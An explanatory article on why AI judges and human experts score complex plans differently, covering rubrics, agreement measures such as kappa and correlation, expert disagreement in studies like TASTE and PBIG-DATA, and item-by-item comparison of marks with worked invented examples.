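# Why AI judges and human experts score the same complex plans differently

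## AI judges, rubrics and the measures of agreement

Investors, universities and grant-making foundations have to judge plans before anyone carries them out. Researchers and some organisations now ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to score such plans. The model's score often differs from a human expert's. The difference can have several separate causes, and comparing the two scores is not enough to identify which one is responsible.

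In an invented example, a charity plans a two-year trial of text-message reminders in twelve rural clinics to find out whether more parents will bring their children for a second vaccination. Its staff must obtain ethical approval, recruit the clinics, build the messaging system, randomly split the clinics into two groups, collect the records and analyse them, and most of these steps depend on an earlier one. A language model gives the plan 4 out of 5, while a doctor who has run trials in such clinics gives it 2.

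Experts also disagree with one another, so perhaps the doctor's score is unusual and three of her colleagues would have given the plan a 4. She may be strict with every plan she reads. The model might have given a 3 on another run. Or both may have noticed the same fault, that the plan allows only four weeks for ethical approval, but the model took off one point for it and she took off three. They could also rate the plan the same on each criterion (barely workable, very useful and very clear) but give workability a different weight. She may also have a different idea of what a good plan is. If she thinks a trial deserves money only when the clinics can keep the reminders going afterwards, and nobody told the model to consider that, the two have judged the plan by different standards. A clearer scoring guide would help with only some of these problems.

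### The terms

An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. An *expert evaluator* is a person with working experience in the plan's field who scores the plan. A *complex plan*, such as the vaccination trial, is a proposal for many dependent steps toward a goal, with several acceptable versions and no answer key.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria or yes/no items that a judge uses to score a plan. In their survey of rubrics for language models, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of detail. A holistic rubric calls for one overall judgment, such as a rating of the plan's quality from 1 to 5. An analytic rubric calls for a separate score on each of several dimensions, such as feasibility, importance and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes/no items, such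 as whether the plan names the committee that must approve the trial. They treat the holistic kind more as a forerunner of the rubric than as a true rubric, because it leaves the judge's standards unwritten.

Judges can disagree even on yes/no items, because each item has a *scoring threshold*, which is how much the plan must do before a judge gives credit. If a plan includes the sentence "we will seek ethical approval", one judge might give credit while another requires the name of the committee and a date.

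A *criterion rating* is the score a judge gives a plan on one criterion, and the *overall score* is the judge's single score for the whole plan. A criterion's *weight* is how much the overall score changes when that criterion's rating changes. Two judges who give identical criterion ratings can still give different overall scores if they weight the criteria differently. Suppose the AI judge and the doctor both rate the vaccination plan 1 for feasibility, 5 for importance and 5 for clarity. If the AI judge's overall score behaves like a plain average, it is 3.67, which rounds to 4. If the doctor's weights are 0.7 for feasibility and 0.15 for each of the other two criteria, her overall score is 0.7 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.2, which rounds to 2.

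In many studies, a formula rather than a judge produces the overall score. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model check each research plan against ten items, and the plan's score was the share of items it met. *Idea2Plan* (2025), a study of how well AI systems write research plans, had its AI judge grade each plan's five sections separately and then combined the section scores. Researchers who use a formula set the weights in advance, as Goel, Hazra and colleagues did by counting all ten items equally. When a person or a model gives the overall score directly, nobody has written the weights down, so they have to be inferred from the scores.

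### Why a plan is harder to grade than an answer

When a question has a known answer, a judge only has to compare a response with it, but a plan has no comparable reference. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questions of the first kind, where the models and three human annotators scored responses against a correct answer.

One reason is that many different plans would work. The charity could split parents at random instead of clinics, or use phone calls, and still learn what it wants to know. A rubric based on one good plan can therefore give another good plan too low a score. The risk is easiest to see where a model writes the rubric from a published paper, as in *IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to propose research ideas. One of its sample rubrics comes from a paper on training a model across many computers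 when some of them may send false data. The rubric includes the particular technique that the paper used, a limit on extreme values that adapts to the share of faulty machines. A proposal that solved the problem another way would get no credit for that item. Goel and colleagues guard against this to some extent by instructing the model that writes their rubrics to include only features that any valid plan must have, and to leave out trivial details and specific results that no planner could have predicted.

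According to Goel and colleagues, the ideal evaluation would be to carry out the plan and see what happens, but this is slow and expensive, and in fields such as medicine it may be unethical to try out plans of unknown quality. So a score for a plan is partly a forecast, and it depends on who is supposed to do the work, since an experienced researcher could well succeed with a plan that a beginner would fail to carry out. The human experts in their study had to say how useful a plan would be to an average graduate student in machine learning.

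The doctor may know that the district's ethics committee meets four times a year, which makes four weeks for approval unrealistic, even if the plan doesn't mention it. An AI judge has to get such knowledge from its training or the rubric, and may not have it. Some rubrics try to supply it. In one example from Goel and colleagues, the goal is a system that keeps improving the documentation of software tools so that language models can use them. Several rubric items repeat requirements already in the goal, such as full automation. Others require the system to try out a wide variety of uses and to have a way to tell when further edits have stopped helping, neither of which the goal mentions. An experienced engineer might look for both without prompting, but a rubric can include only what its author knows and thinks to write down.

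### Scoring one plan or choosing between two

A judge can score a single plan, usually called point-wise scoring, or pick the better of two, usually called pair-wise scoring. *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms.

Single scoring puts every plan on a common scale and can show that all the plans in a batch are poor. It works only if a 4 means the same thing for every plan and every judge. Choosing the better of two plans doesn't require a shared scale. If the doctor gives two plans 2 and 1 and the AI judge gives them 4 and 3, they disagree about each plan's score but agree about which plan is better. However, the choice can't show whether either plan deserves the money. It also takes more work, since a hundred plans make 4,950 possible pairs.

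Comparing texts in pairs and scoring them one at a time lead to different errors. Camuffo and colleagues review evidence that AI judges comparing texts tend to favour whichever text is in a certain position, often the last, and they recommend randomising the order as a minimum. Showing each pair in both orders is a stricter check. The same literature shows that AI judges reward longer and more polished texts even when the substance is no better. When a model scores texts one at a time, it can give the same text different scores on different runs, even at the setting that should make its output repeatable.

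Some studies collect both scores and pairwise choices. In a study by Goel and colleagues, experts gave each of two plans an overall score from 1 to 10, then judged which was better on soundness, feasibility and three other criteria. Overall scores and criterion choices are different kinds of data, and no single measure of agreement suits both.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and correlation

Three measures recur in studies of AI judges. *Percentage agreement*, the simplest, is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It works for scores, yes/no items and choices between two plans, but it depends heavily on what counts as the same verdict. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI emotional support rather than plans, reports that two AI judges agreed on 66 per cent of pairwise comparisons when a tie counted as a verdict, and on 82 per cent of those that neither judge called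 a tie.

It also takes no account of luck. Two judges who toss coins will agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this with the formula

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. The invented table below has an AI judge and an expert deciding whether to fund each of 50 plans.

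| | Expert: fund | Expert: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI judge: fund** | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| **AI judge: reject** | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| **Total** | 20 | 30 | 50 |

They agree on 18 + 18 = 36 plans, so Pₒ is 0.72. To work out chance agreement, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, suggests imagining that each judge tosses a biased coin that comes up "yes" as often as that judge says yes. The AI judge funds 60 per cent of the plans and the expert 40 per cent. Both coins would come up "yes" (fund) in 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of cases and "no" (reject) in 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so Pₑ is 0.48. Kappa is then (0.72 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.46, which means the two judges disagree a little over half as often as the coins would.

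Kappa does not show whether the AI judge or the expert is more lenient. If the 12 and the 2 in the table were swapped, the expert would be the more lenient of the two, but kappa would be the same.

Kappa also gives odd results when one verdict is rare, as in a competition that funds very few applicants. Suppose the AI judge funds two plans out of 50, the expert funds two different ones, and both reject the other 46. They agree on 92 per cent of the plans, yet kappa is −0.04, because two judges who reject nearly everything would agree about that often by chance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, explains some of its own near-zero kappas this way. Both figures are correct, but either one alone would mislead a reader. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend looking at agreement on each verdict separately, which here would be zero for "fund" and about 96 per cent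 for "reject".

On a five-point scale, plain kappa, like percentage agreement, treats a 4 against a 3 as just as much of a miss as a 5 against a 1. Weighted kappa corrects this by penalizing larger gaps more. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so the two-point gap over the vaccination plan counts four times as much as a one-point gap. For this reason, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses weighted kappa for its one graded score.

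*Correlation* measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. For an AI judge's scores x and an expert's scores y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

and it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to the ranks of the plans in place of their scores. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, follow a common division of labour across 20 sets of language data: kappa where the verdicts are categories, Spearman where they are grades.

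The formula for correlation subtracts each judge's average score, so a constant difference in strictness does not affect the result. If the expert gives three plans 1, 2 and 3 and the AI judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the two never agree. A difference in spread does not affect it either, so only a difference in the order of the scores is sure to change the correlation. This matters most when a score is used to make a decision. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports the average distance between the AI judge's grades and the human ones alongside correlation, and uses kappa to measure agreement on whether an answer passes.

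All three measures compare the AI judge's score with a human score, and the choice of human score can change the result a lot. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites an AI judge that matched at least one expert in 83 per cent of cases but the majority of experts in only 51 per cent. The measures also don't show why a judge gave a score. An AI judge and an expert can both give a plan 3 out of 5, one because the idea is stale and the other because the budget is too small. Bavaresco and colleagues also point out that people and models may agree simply because they have the same biases.

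### Where AI judges of plans are in use

According to Camuffo and colleagues, strategy researchers use AI judges to score business plans, investor pitches and merger announcements, and treat the scores as data. Some have used a five-dimension rubric to screen entrepreneurs' submissions. Camuffo and colleagues advise against relying on AI judges for high-stakes decisions about individuals, where a human must be accountable for the result. In computer science, AI judges most often score research plans, and they often replace experts whose time is too expensive, as in Idea2Plan.

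AI judges also help to train the models that write plans. In Goel and colleagues' method, a model writes eight plans for the same research goal. A frozen copy of the model, which is given a rubric that the writer is not, checks each plan item by item. An item counts as met only if the copy finds no breach of seven general guidelines, which include overlooking no flaws and wasting no effort. The plan's reward is the share of items met, less a penalty if the plan runs over 750 words, and training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely. *PaperGym* (2026) also uses a frozen model to grade research plans, once against a question-specific rubric and once against seven general criteria. *IdeaAnchor*, by Chen and colleagues, also uses the share of items met as a reward.

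This kind of training compares plans only with others for the same goal, so an AI judge that added the same amount to every plan's score would do no harm. But a judge so lenient that it ticked every item for every plan would be useless, because there would be no differences to learn from. Goel and colleagues told their grader to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it because small models tended to be too lenient. A constant error matters more to a foundation that funds every plan with a score of 4 or higher. If an AI judge ranked the plans exactly as the foundation's experts do but scored each one two points higher, the foundation would fund the vaccination trial and every other plan to which the experts had given a 2.

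## How far human experts agree with one another about plans

An AI judge's agreement with experts means little without the *expert agreement rate*, which is how often experts agree with one another. For example, an AI judge and an expert might prefer the same plan in 60 per cent of pairs. If two experts would agree on 95 per cent of the pairs, the AI judge is a poor substitute for either of them, but if they would agree on only 60 per cent, it matches the expert as often as a colleague would.

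The rate at which experts agree with one another is a baseline that an AI judge can exceed. Suppose that for every pair of plans, 70 per cent of experts prefer one plan and 30 per cent prefer the other. Two experts picked at random will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). An AI judge that always chose the majority's favourite would agree with a random expert 70 per cent of the time, the highest rate any judge could reach.

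In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts compare research reports rather than plans. AI systems had written these long reports in answer to scientific questions. An AI judge matched the experts' preferences on 51.6 per cent of pairs, which is low but close to the 55.0 per cent on which two experts matched each other. Expert agreement rose to 82.9 per cent when Hwang and colleagues gave half credit to cases where one expert called a tie and the other did not. It was also higher when the reports came from systems of clearly different quality, so a rate from one study is a poor baseline for another.

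### Solo scores and discussion in TASTE

*TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from AI systems, agree about research proposals. The work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the programme. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote a question that might have prompted each one, and the team added some questions of their own. The model then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. Several rounds of selection left 45 questions with three proposals each, or 135 proposals in total. Each proposal is short, at roughly 280 words, and sets out a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach.

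Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical idea from a language model and 5 meant the level of an experienced full-time researcher. They also scored the research direction and the approach separately, wrote comments, and rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. Under the rubric, they were to judge the ideas themselves, not how well each one answered its question.

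The researchers first worked alone, with 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. They then split into pairs and spent an hour discussing their differences on the same questions while the team recorded them. Afterwards, each researcher revised her own scores and did not have to reach a consensus with her partner. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the two in the other pair, since partners who had just discussed a proposal might agree only because one had persuaded the other.

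The table shows the share of comparisons in which a researcher and someone from the other pair preferred the same proposal. Choosing at random would produce 50 per cent agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Experienced researchers working alone agreed 53 per cent of the time, about as often as coin flips would. Discussion did not help overall, as agreement afterwards was 49 per cent. The rise from 53 to 68 per cent that Baig and colleagues report combines the effect of discussion with the removal of every judgment made with less than strong confidence. Among strong-confidence judgments alone, agreement rose from 59 to 68 per cent. That rise can't be attributed purely to discussion either, because researchers could revise their confidence as well as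 their scores, so the judgments compared before and after are not the same ones. The 68 per cent figure is also based on only 58 comparisons, which gives it a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

Some evidence suggests that the discussion did more than cancel out individual slips. Averaging two partners' solo scores does that without any discussion, but it gave only 57 per cent agreement. Baig and colleagues conclude that the partners learned things from each other that were not in their solo scores, though this comparison is also small.

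Low agreement among experts can make other results hard to interpret. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers chose between model-written proposals and paraphrased human ones, and each kind won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, and Baig and colleagues attribute the even split mostly to noise rather than to equal quality.

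### How the 77 per cent was estimated

To build a test for AI judges, Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest preferences. A pair of proposals qualified if one researcher, after discussion, had strong confidence in her scores for both and those scores differed by at least two points. Her preference became the *gold label*, the answer that counts as correct. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

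In 74 of those pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues simulated a second opinion. For each proposal, they randomly drew one of the scores given by the two researchers who had not discussed it with the researcher who assigned the gold label. They counted the proposal with the higher drawn score as the second opinion's choice.

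Across the benchmark, outside researchers' second opinions matched the gold label 77 per cent of the time on the 85 pairs that gave a clear preference. Suppose the gold label ranks proposal A above proposal B, the two outside researchers who scored A gave it a 4 and a 3, and the two who scored B gave it a 3 and a 2. Drawing one score for each proposal gives four possible comparisons. Three agree with the label, and the fourth is a 3–3 tie, which is not counted.

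The figure could easily have been a few points higher or lower. Baig and colleagues discarded pairs to meet the cap of ten, and when they discarded different ones at random, the estimate ranged from 70 to 82 per cent. Their summary notes that a direct comparison with researchers who had scored both proposals gives 83 per cent. That comparison is possible for only 50 of the 92 pairs. Four proposals appear ten times each, and the human figure falls to about 70 per cent on the 52 pairs that don't include them. One researcher supplied about 40 per cent of the gold labels, so an AI judge's score depends heavily on how closely it agrees with her.

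### The best model's 60 per cent

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the gold-label proposal in 60 per cent of pairs, and the worst did so in 41 per cent. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 is only just distinguishable from chance, and the results don't show that it is better than the models that scored 59 and 58. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, scored 51 per cent when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62 per cent when asked for its own. Baig and colleagues attribute part of the models' errors to the order of the proposals and to an excessive focus on the question behind them.

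The gap between 60 and 77 per cent is wider than the study can support as a comparison of models with individual experts. It narrows to 62 and 70 per cent on the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals. The researchers had also discussed each proposal with a partner, while the model worked alone. When Baig and colleagues applied the same confidence and score-gap filters to the solo scores, agreement on pairs from different questions was 59 per cent, compared with 79 per cent after discussion. The solo figure comes from a different set of pairs, so it can't be compared directly with Fable 5's score, but it suggests that much of the human lead depends on the discussion.

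### Why the researchers disagreed

The recordings gave Baig and colleagues 129 disagreements to sort by main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will carry over to new cases | 23% |
| Different views or weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
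| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Fable 5, an AI model, summarised the transcripts, devised the categories from its summaries and assigned each disagreement to one of them. The shares are best read as rough proportions, especially as disagreements do not always have one main cause. In one discussion, two researchers differed over a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) leave detectable traces. The first liked it as a simple starting point and said she had not seen relevant papers. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing research that found jailbroken models sometimes lie. They differed both in how they valued novelty and in what they had read. They agreed to disagree, although she softened enough to give both proposals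 a 3.

Misreading, confusing text and gaps in knowledge account for about a third of the disagreements. Better writing, more time or a conversation could remove many of these, and spending six minutes per proposal probably made them more common. The two largest causes, which together account for 44 per cent, are disagreements about whether the technique will work and, when both researchers expect it to work, about whether the result would matter. These are harder to remove because they can persist even when both researchers understand the plan perfectly. An AI judge that reads the plan carefully and agrees with one researcher will still be wrong by the other's standard.

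### What filtering for agreement removes

The filters raised agreement in TASTE from near chance to 77 per cent by discarding most of the judgments. They first removed pairs scored less than two points apart. They also removed cases in which the researchers felt unsure, and left four of the ten experts with no gold labels, although those experts' scores still helped to check other people's.

Filtering the pairs this way makes sense for a test that needs right answers, but it changes what the test measures. A foundation with money for one more project often has to choose between two plans that its experts rate 3, and TASTE contains no such pairs. A high score on the filtered pairs would show that an AI judge can identify which of two plans one confident expert finds much better, but not how it would choose between two plans with the same rating.

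AI judges may also look better on filtered data. In the study of research reports, the AI judge's agreement with experts rose from 51.6 to 62.4 per cent when Hwang and colleagues counted only the cases on which the experts agreed. TASTE gives weaker evidence of the same effect. Fable 5 matched the gold label on 64 per cent of the 63 pairs where most outside opinions supported the label, and on 56 per cent of the 16 where most opposed it. So filtering on one researcher's confidence does not guarantee a consensus, and an AI judge that sided with the majority of outside opinions would be marked wrong on all 16 of those pairs.

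Baig and colleagues chose the filters partly because they raised agreement, and then measured agreement on the same data. Some of the increase may therefore be due to chance and may not recur with a new group of researchers.

### Modelling a consensus or individual experts

If experts disagree because they have different standards, a researcher building an AI judge has to decide whose standards it should follow. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, tested two answers on PBIG-DATA, a dataset of 307 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. It includes 3,109 scores from experts with at least five years' experience in the relevant field, who rated the ideas on specificity, technical validity, innovativeness, competitive advantage, need and market size. The ideas describe a product and how to build it, so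 they are closer to outlines than to full plans.

Hirota and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa but can handle several judges, graded scales and missing scores. All the experts used the same rubric, which described every score in writing. For the ideas in language technology and materials chemistry, nine of the twelve alphas were below 0.1. The alpha for market size was 0.48 in language technology but only 0.08 in materials chemistry.

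Hirota and colleagues report that the experts agreed better on which ideas were above average. For each pair of experts, the researchers listed the ideas that each had scored above her own median, then divided the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio was generally higher than alpha, but the comparison is misleading. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would have a ratio of about a third and an alpha of about zero, so a ratio of 0.4 is barely better than chance.

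Their experiment with AI judges is better evidence that the experts had stable standards of their own. They gave the same model up to nine examples of scored ideas and asked it to predict one expert's score for a new idea. The examples were scored by that expert for the *personalized* judge and by other experts for the *aggregate* judge. No example came from the same patent as the new idea, so the model could not copy the score of a similar product.

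The personalized judge usually agreed more closely with the expert. With GPT-5 mini, alpha for need was 0.40 with the expert's own examples and 0.19 with other people's, and for market size it was 0.26 and 0.05. But on specificity, technical validity and competitive advantage, even the personalized judge's alpha was close to zero, and on innovativeness the two kinds of judge did equally well.

One idea took a patented method for customising screens and applied it to electronic medical records. The expert and the personalized judge both gave it 2 for innovativeness, while the aggregate judge gave it 4. The personalized judge described it as a known use that nobody had yet explored widely, and the aggregate judge described it as plausible but not obvious. The descriptions are similar, and the judges differ mainly in their scoring threshold.

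In tests with another family of models, the personalized judge matched an expert's list of above-median ideas better on five of the six dimensions, so it seems to have learned some of her preferences as well as how strict or lenient she is. Learning only her strictness would help it match her scores but not this list, which stays the same if she takes a point off every idea.

The aggregate judge was given a mixture of other people's scores, but Hirota and colleagues graded it on one expert's score rather than the panel's average, so the experiment does not show that a consensus is a bad target. If the charity wants to know what the doctor will say about its vaccination trial, examples of her past scores should help, but predicting her view is not enough if five doctors vote on the funding. TASTE's main test is closer to the case of the single doctor, since the model was prompted to predict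 a particular researcher's preference.

### Does deeper expertise change the baseline?

Experts differ in knowledge as well as in standards. In the study of research reports, Hwang and colleagues first had experts judge answers to questions in or near their own fields. In a second round, the experts wrote questions about topics they knew in depth, often from their own research, and judged the answers. The AI judge's overall score matched the experts' preference on 65.0 per cent of 60 pairs in the first round and 57.3 per cent of 75 pairs in the second. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert.

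An eight-point gap could easily be chance with so few pairs, and the second round also replaced one of the systems that wrote the reports. The effect was also not uniform, since the AI judge agreed more with the deep experts on whether each passage was relevant to the question, at 54.7 per cent against 43.3.

In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues showed the experts cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about relevance, along with the judge's reasons. Near-experts switched to the AI judge's answer more often than deep experts, who were more inclined to call the difference a matter of opinion. So experts who see an AI judge's verdict before settling on their own may agree with it partly out of deference, especially if they know the subject less well.

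### AI judges agree with one another more than with people

Evidence from other kinds of text suggests that, when experts are scarce, it is unsafe to trust a score just because several AI judges agree on it. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges of answers in Indian languages, with three human raters for each answer in one of their two datasets. For ratings of whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.36 between two AI judges and also between two people, but only 0.21 between an AI judge and a person. For pairwise choices between health answers, kappa was 0.445 among AI judges and 0.128 between AI judges and people.

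The gap was smaller for criteria that raters could check. The correlation between AI judges and people was 0.42 on whether an answer met the task's stated requirements, not far below the 0.47 between two people. Few criteria for plans can be checked this way. For example, raters can check whether the vaccination plan names an ethics committee, but not whether parents will respond to the messages.

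Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found a similar pattern in AI-written assessments of human rights cases. When scoring how thorough each step of the reasoning was, three AI judges had an alpha of 0.41 and three law students had an alpha of 0.09. The students agreed more closely than their alpha suggests. Their scores were within a point of each other 87 per cent of the time, but nearly all were high, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. The AI judges' correlations with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33, are better evidence of a mismatch between the two groups. On conciseness, the AI judges barely agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.08.

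Models trained on similar text in similar ways may overlook the same things. If five of them give the vaccination plan a 4 because they all lack information about how rarely the ethics committee meets, the charity in effect learns no more from the five scores than it would from one.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for deciding whether an AI judge could replace one of several human annotators (here, the experts who score the plans). It requires at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 examples. It assesses whether the AI judge is as good an alternative as recruiting another person, after giving the AI credit for its lower cost. An accompanying measure, the average advantage probability, estimates how often the AI judge's verdict is at least as good as that of a randomly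 chosen annotator, for instance by being as close to the majority.

An AI judge can be compared with doctors by leaving out each doctor in turn and checking whether that doctor or the AI judge is closer to the other doctors' average score. In an invented example, three doctors give a plan 2, 3 and 3, and the AI judge gives it 4. When the doctor who gave 2 is left out, the other two average 3, so she and the AI judge are each one point away. When either doctor who gave 3 is left out, the other two average 2.5, so that doctor is half a point away and the AI judge is a point and a half away. The AI judge does as well as the doctor in one comparison out of three. Repeating this over 50 or more plans would show whether it generally does as well as the doctors.

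The AI judge and the person need to be compared against the same target, because an average of several people's scores is less erratic than one person's score and therefore easier to match. On the checkable criterion in the Indian-language study, Mukherjee and colleagues found that comparing AI judges with the average of three raters raised their correlation from 0.42 to 0.52. The easier target alone would have put them above the correlation of 0.47 between two individual people.

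On nine of the ten datasets Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed their test with some form of prompt. The datasets cover a range of language and image tasks, and a model that passes on them may not pass on plans. Calderon and colleagues also describe versions of the test for a single expert and for subjective tasks where minority opinions deserve respect. These versions would suit experts like those in PBIG-DATA.

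The test compares an AI judge with human experts, so it is easier to pass when the experts agree less with one another. TASTE's researchers agreed on 53 per cent of comparisons in their solo scores, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. If a foundation's experts agreed this little, replacing one of them with random choices would barely change the agreement figures, so the foundation should find out why they disagree before it tests a replacement.

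## Comparing scores item by item on a rubric

Two judges who notice the same fault in a plan can still give it different marks, because one requires more than the other to award the same mark. This can show up in the marks for separate rubric items but not in an overall score. The overall scores are still worth comparing first because they show what kind of difference needs explaining.

### Level, spread and order

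Suppose an expert and an AI judge score the same five plans.

| Plan | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| AI judge | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Squared gap | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average of the squared gaps is 7/5, or 1.40. It splits exactly into three parts:

mean squared gap = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two judges' average scores, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their scores (calculated by dividing by the number of plans, not by one less), and r is Pearson's correlation.

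The formula holds because, for any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance (the standard deviation squared). For the gaps between two judges' scores, the square of the average is (m₁ − m₂)². The variance is s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂, which rearranges into the formula's other two parts.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Level: one judge scores higher on average | (3.0 − 3.6)² | 0.36 |
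| Spread: one judge uses more of the scale | (1.414 − 0.490)² | 0.85 |
| Order: the scores don't rise and fall together | 2 × 1.414 × 0.490 × (1 − 0.866) | 0.19 |

The AI judge is more generous on average, but most of the gap comes from spread, because it gives nothing except 3s and 4s.

Shifting and stretching the AI judge's scores would leave a gap larger than 0.19, because stretching the scores also stretches the disagreements about order. The best straight-line conversion turns each 3 into 1.5 and leaves each 4 as it is, which gives a mean squared gap of 0.50. Most of that gap comes from plans C, D and E. The expert gave them 3, 4 and 5, but the AI judge gave all three the same score, so no conversion can separate them. A small order term may therefore mean only that one judge hardly distinguishes between plans.

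The item-by-item scores also can't show why the AI judge is more generous. The AI judge may have missed faults that the expert saw, or it may have noticed them and deducted fewer points.

### Cross-tabulating the marks

To compare scores item by item, both judges mark every item on every plan without seeing each other's marks. In an invented example, the charity's doctor and an AI judge each check ten trial plans against ten yes/no items, producing 100 marks each.

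| | Expert: met | Expert: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI judge: met** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **AI judge: not met** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The AI judge and the expert agree on 80 marks. The other 20 are 15 *false credits*, where the AI judge credits an item that the expert does not, and 5 *false refusals*, where it withholds credit that the expert gives. "False" here means only that the mark differs from the expert's. The AI judge is lenient overall, crediting an average of 6 items out of 10 per plan against the expert's 5. Ten disagreements of each kind would also have produced 80 per cent agreement, but with no overall leniency.

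Studies often report the same information as *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of the AI judge's credits that the expert also gave, here 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent. Recall is the share of the expert's credits that the AI judge also gave, here 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. If recall is higher than precision, the AI judge gave more credits than the expert.

If the judges differed only in their thresholds, the same judge would be the stricter one in every disagreement, because any passage good enough for the stricter judge would also satisfy the more lenient one. The five false refusals therefore need another explanation. The AI judge may have overlooked a passage or understood an item differently.

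The next step is to make a separate table for each item. Suppose that 9 of the 15 false credits concern the item "the timetable allows for ethical approval". The AI judge may credit any timetable that mentions approval, while the doctor requires one that leaves enough weeks for it. Rewording the item to require at least three months would remove that difference. If the false credits were spread evenly over all ten items, that would suggest the AI judge is lenient in general.

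The AI judge's written explanations can help distinguish a missed fault from a tolerated one. If the judge notes that the plan allows only four weeks but still gives credit, it has detected the problem and has a lower threshold for giving credit. If it doesn't mention the four weeks, it may have missed the problem.

Total scores can hide disagreements about individual items. The doctor and the AI judge could each credit a plan with six of the ten rubric items but disagree about four, if the judge wrongly credits two and wrongly refuses credit for two others.

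### Lenient judges in Idea2Plan

In *Idea2Plan*, two annotators separately marked every rubric item for 30 AI-written research plans. They agreed on 88.4 per cent of the items (a kappa of 0.768), and a third annotator settled the disagreements. Five AI judges then marked the same items.

All five AI judges gave more false credits than false refusals. The published precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that the annotators credited about 44 per cent of the items, so it is possible to estimate how often each judge made each kind of error. These estimates, in the last two columns below, are approximate because the published figures are averages over plans.

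| AI judge | Precision | Recall | Share of uncredited items it credited | Share of credited items it refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 7% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 0.858 | 0.918 | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.771 | 0.878 | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.744 | 0.911 | 25% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.970 | 28% | 3% |

The models, all from OpenAI, marked the same plans against the same items, so the differences between rows come from the models. GPT-5-mini rarely rejected an item that the annotators had credited, but it also credited more than a quarter of those they had not. It would have given the average plan about 58 per cent of the items, compared with the annotators' 44 per cent. o4-mini, which the researchers chose as the judge for their main experiments, would have given about 47 per cent.

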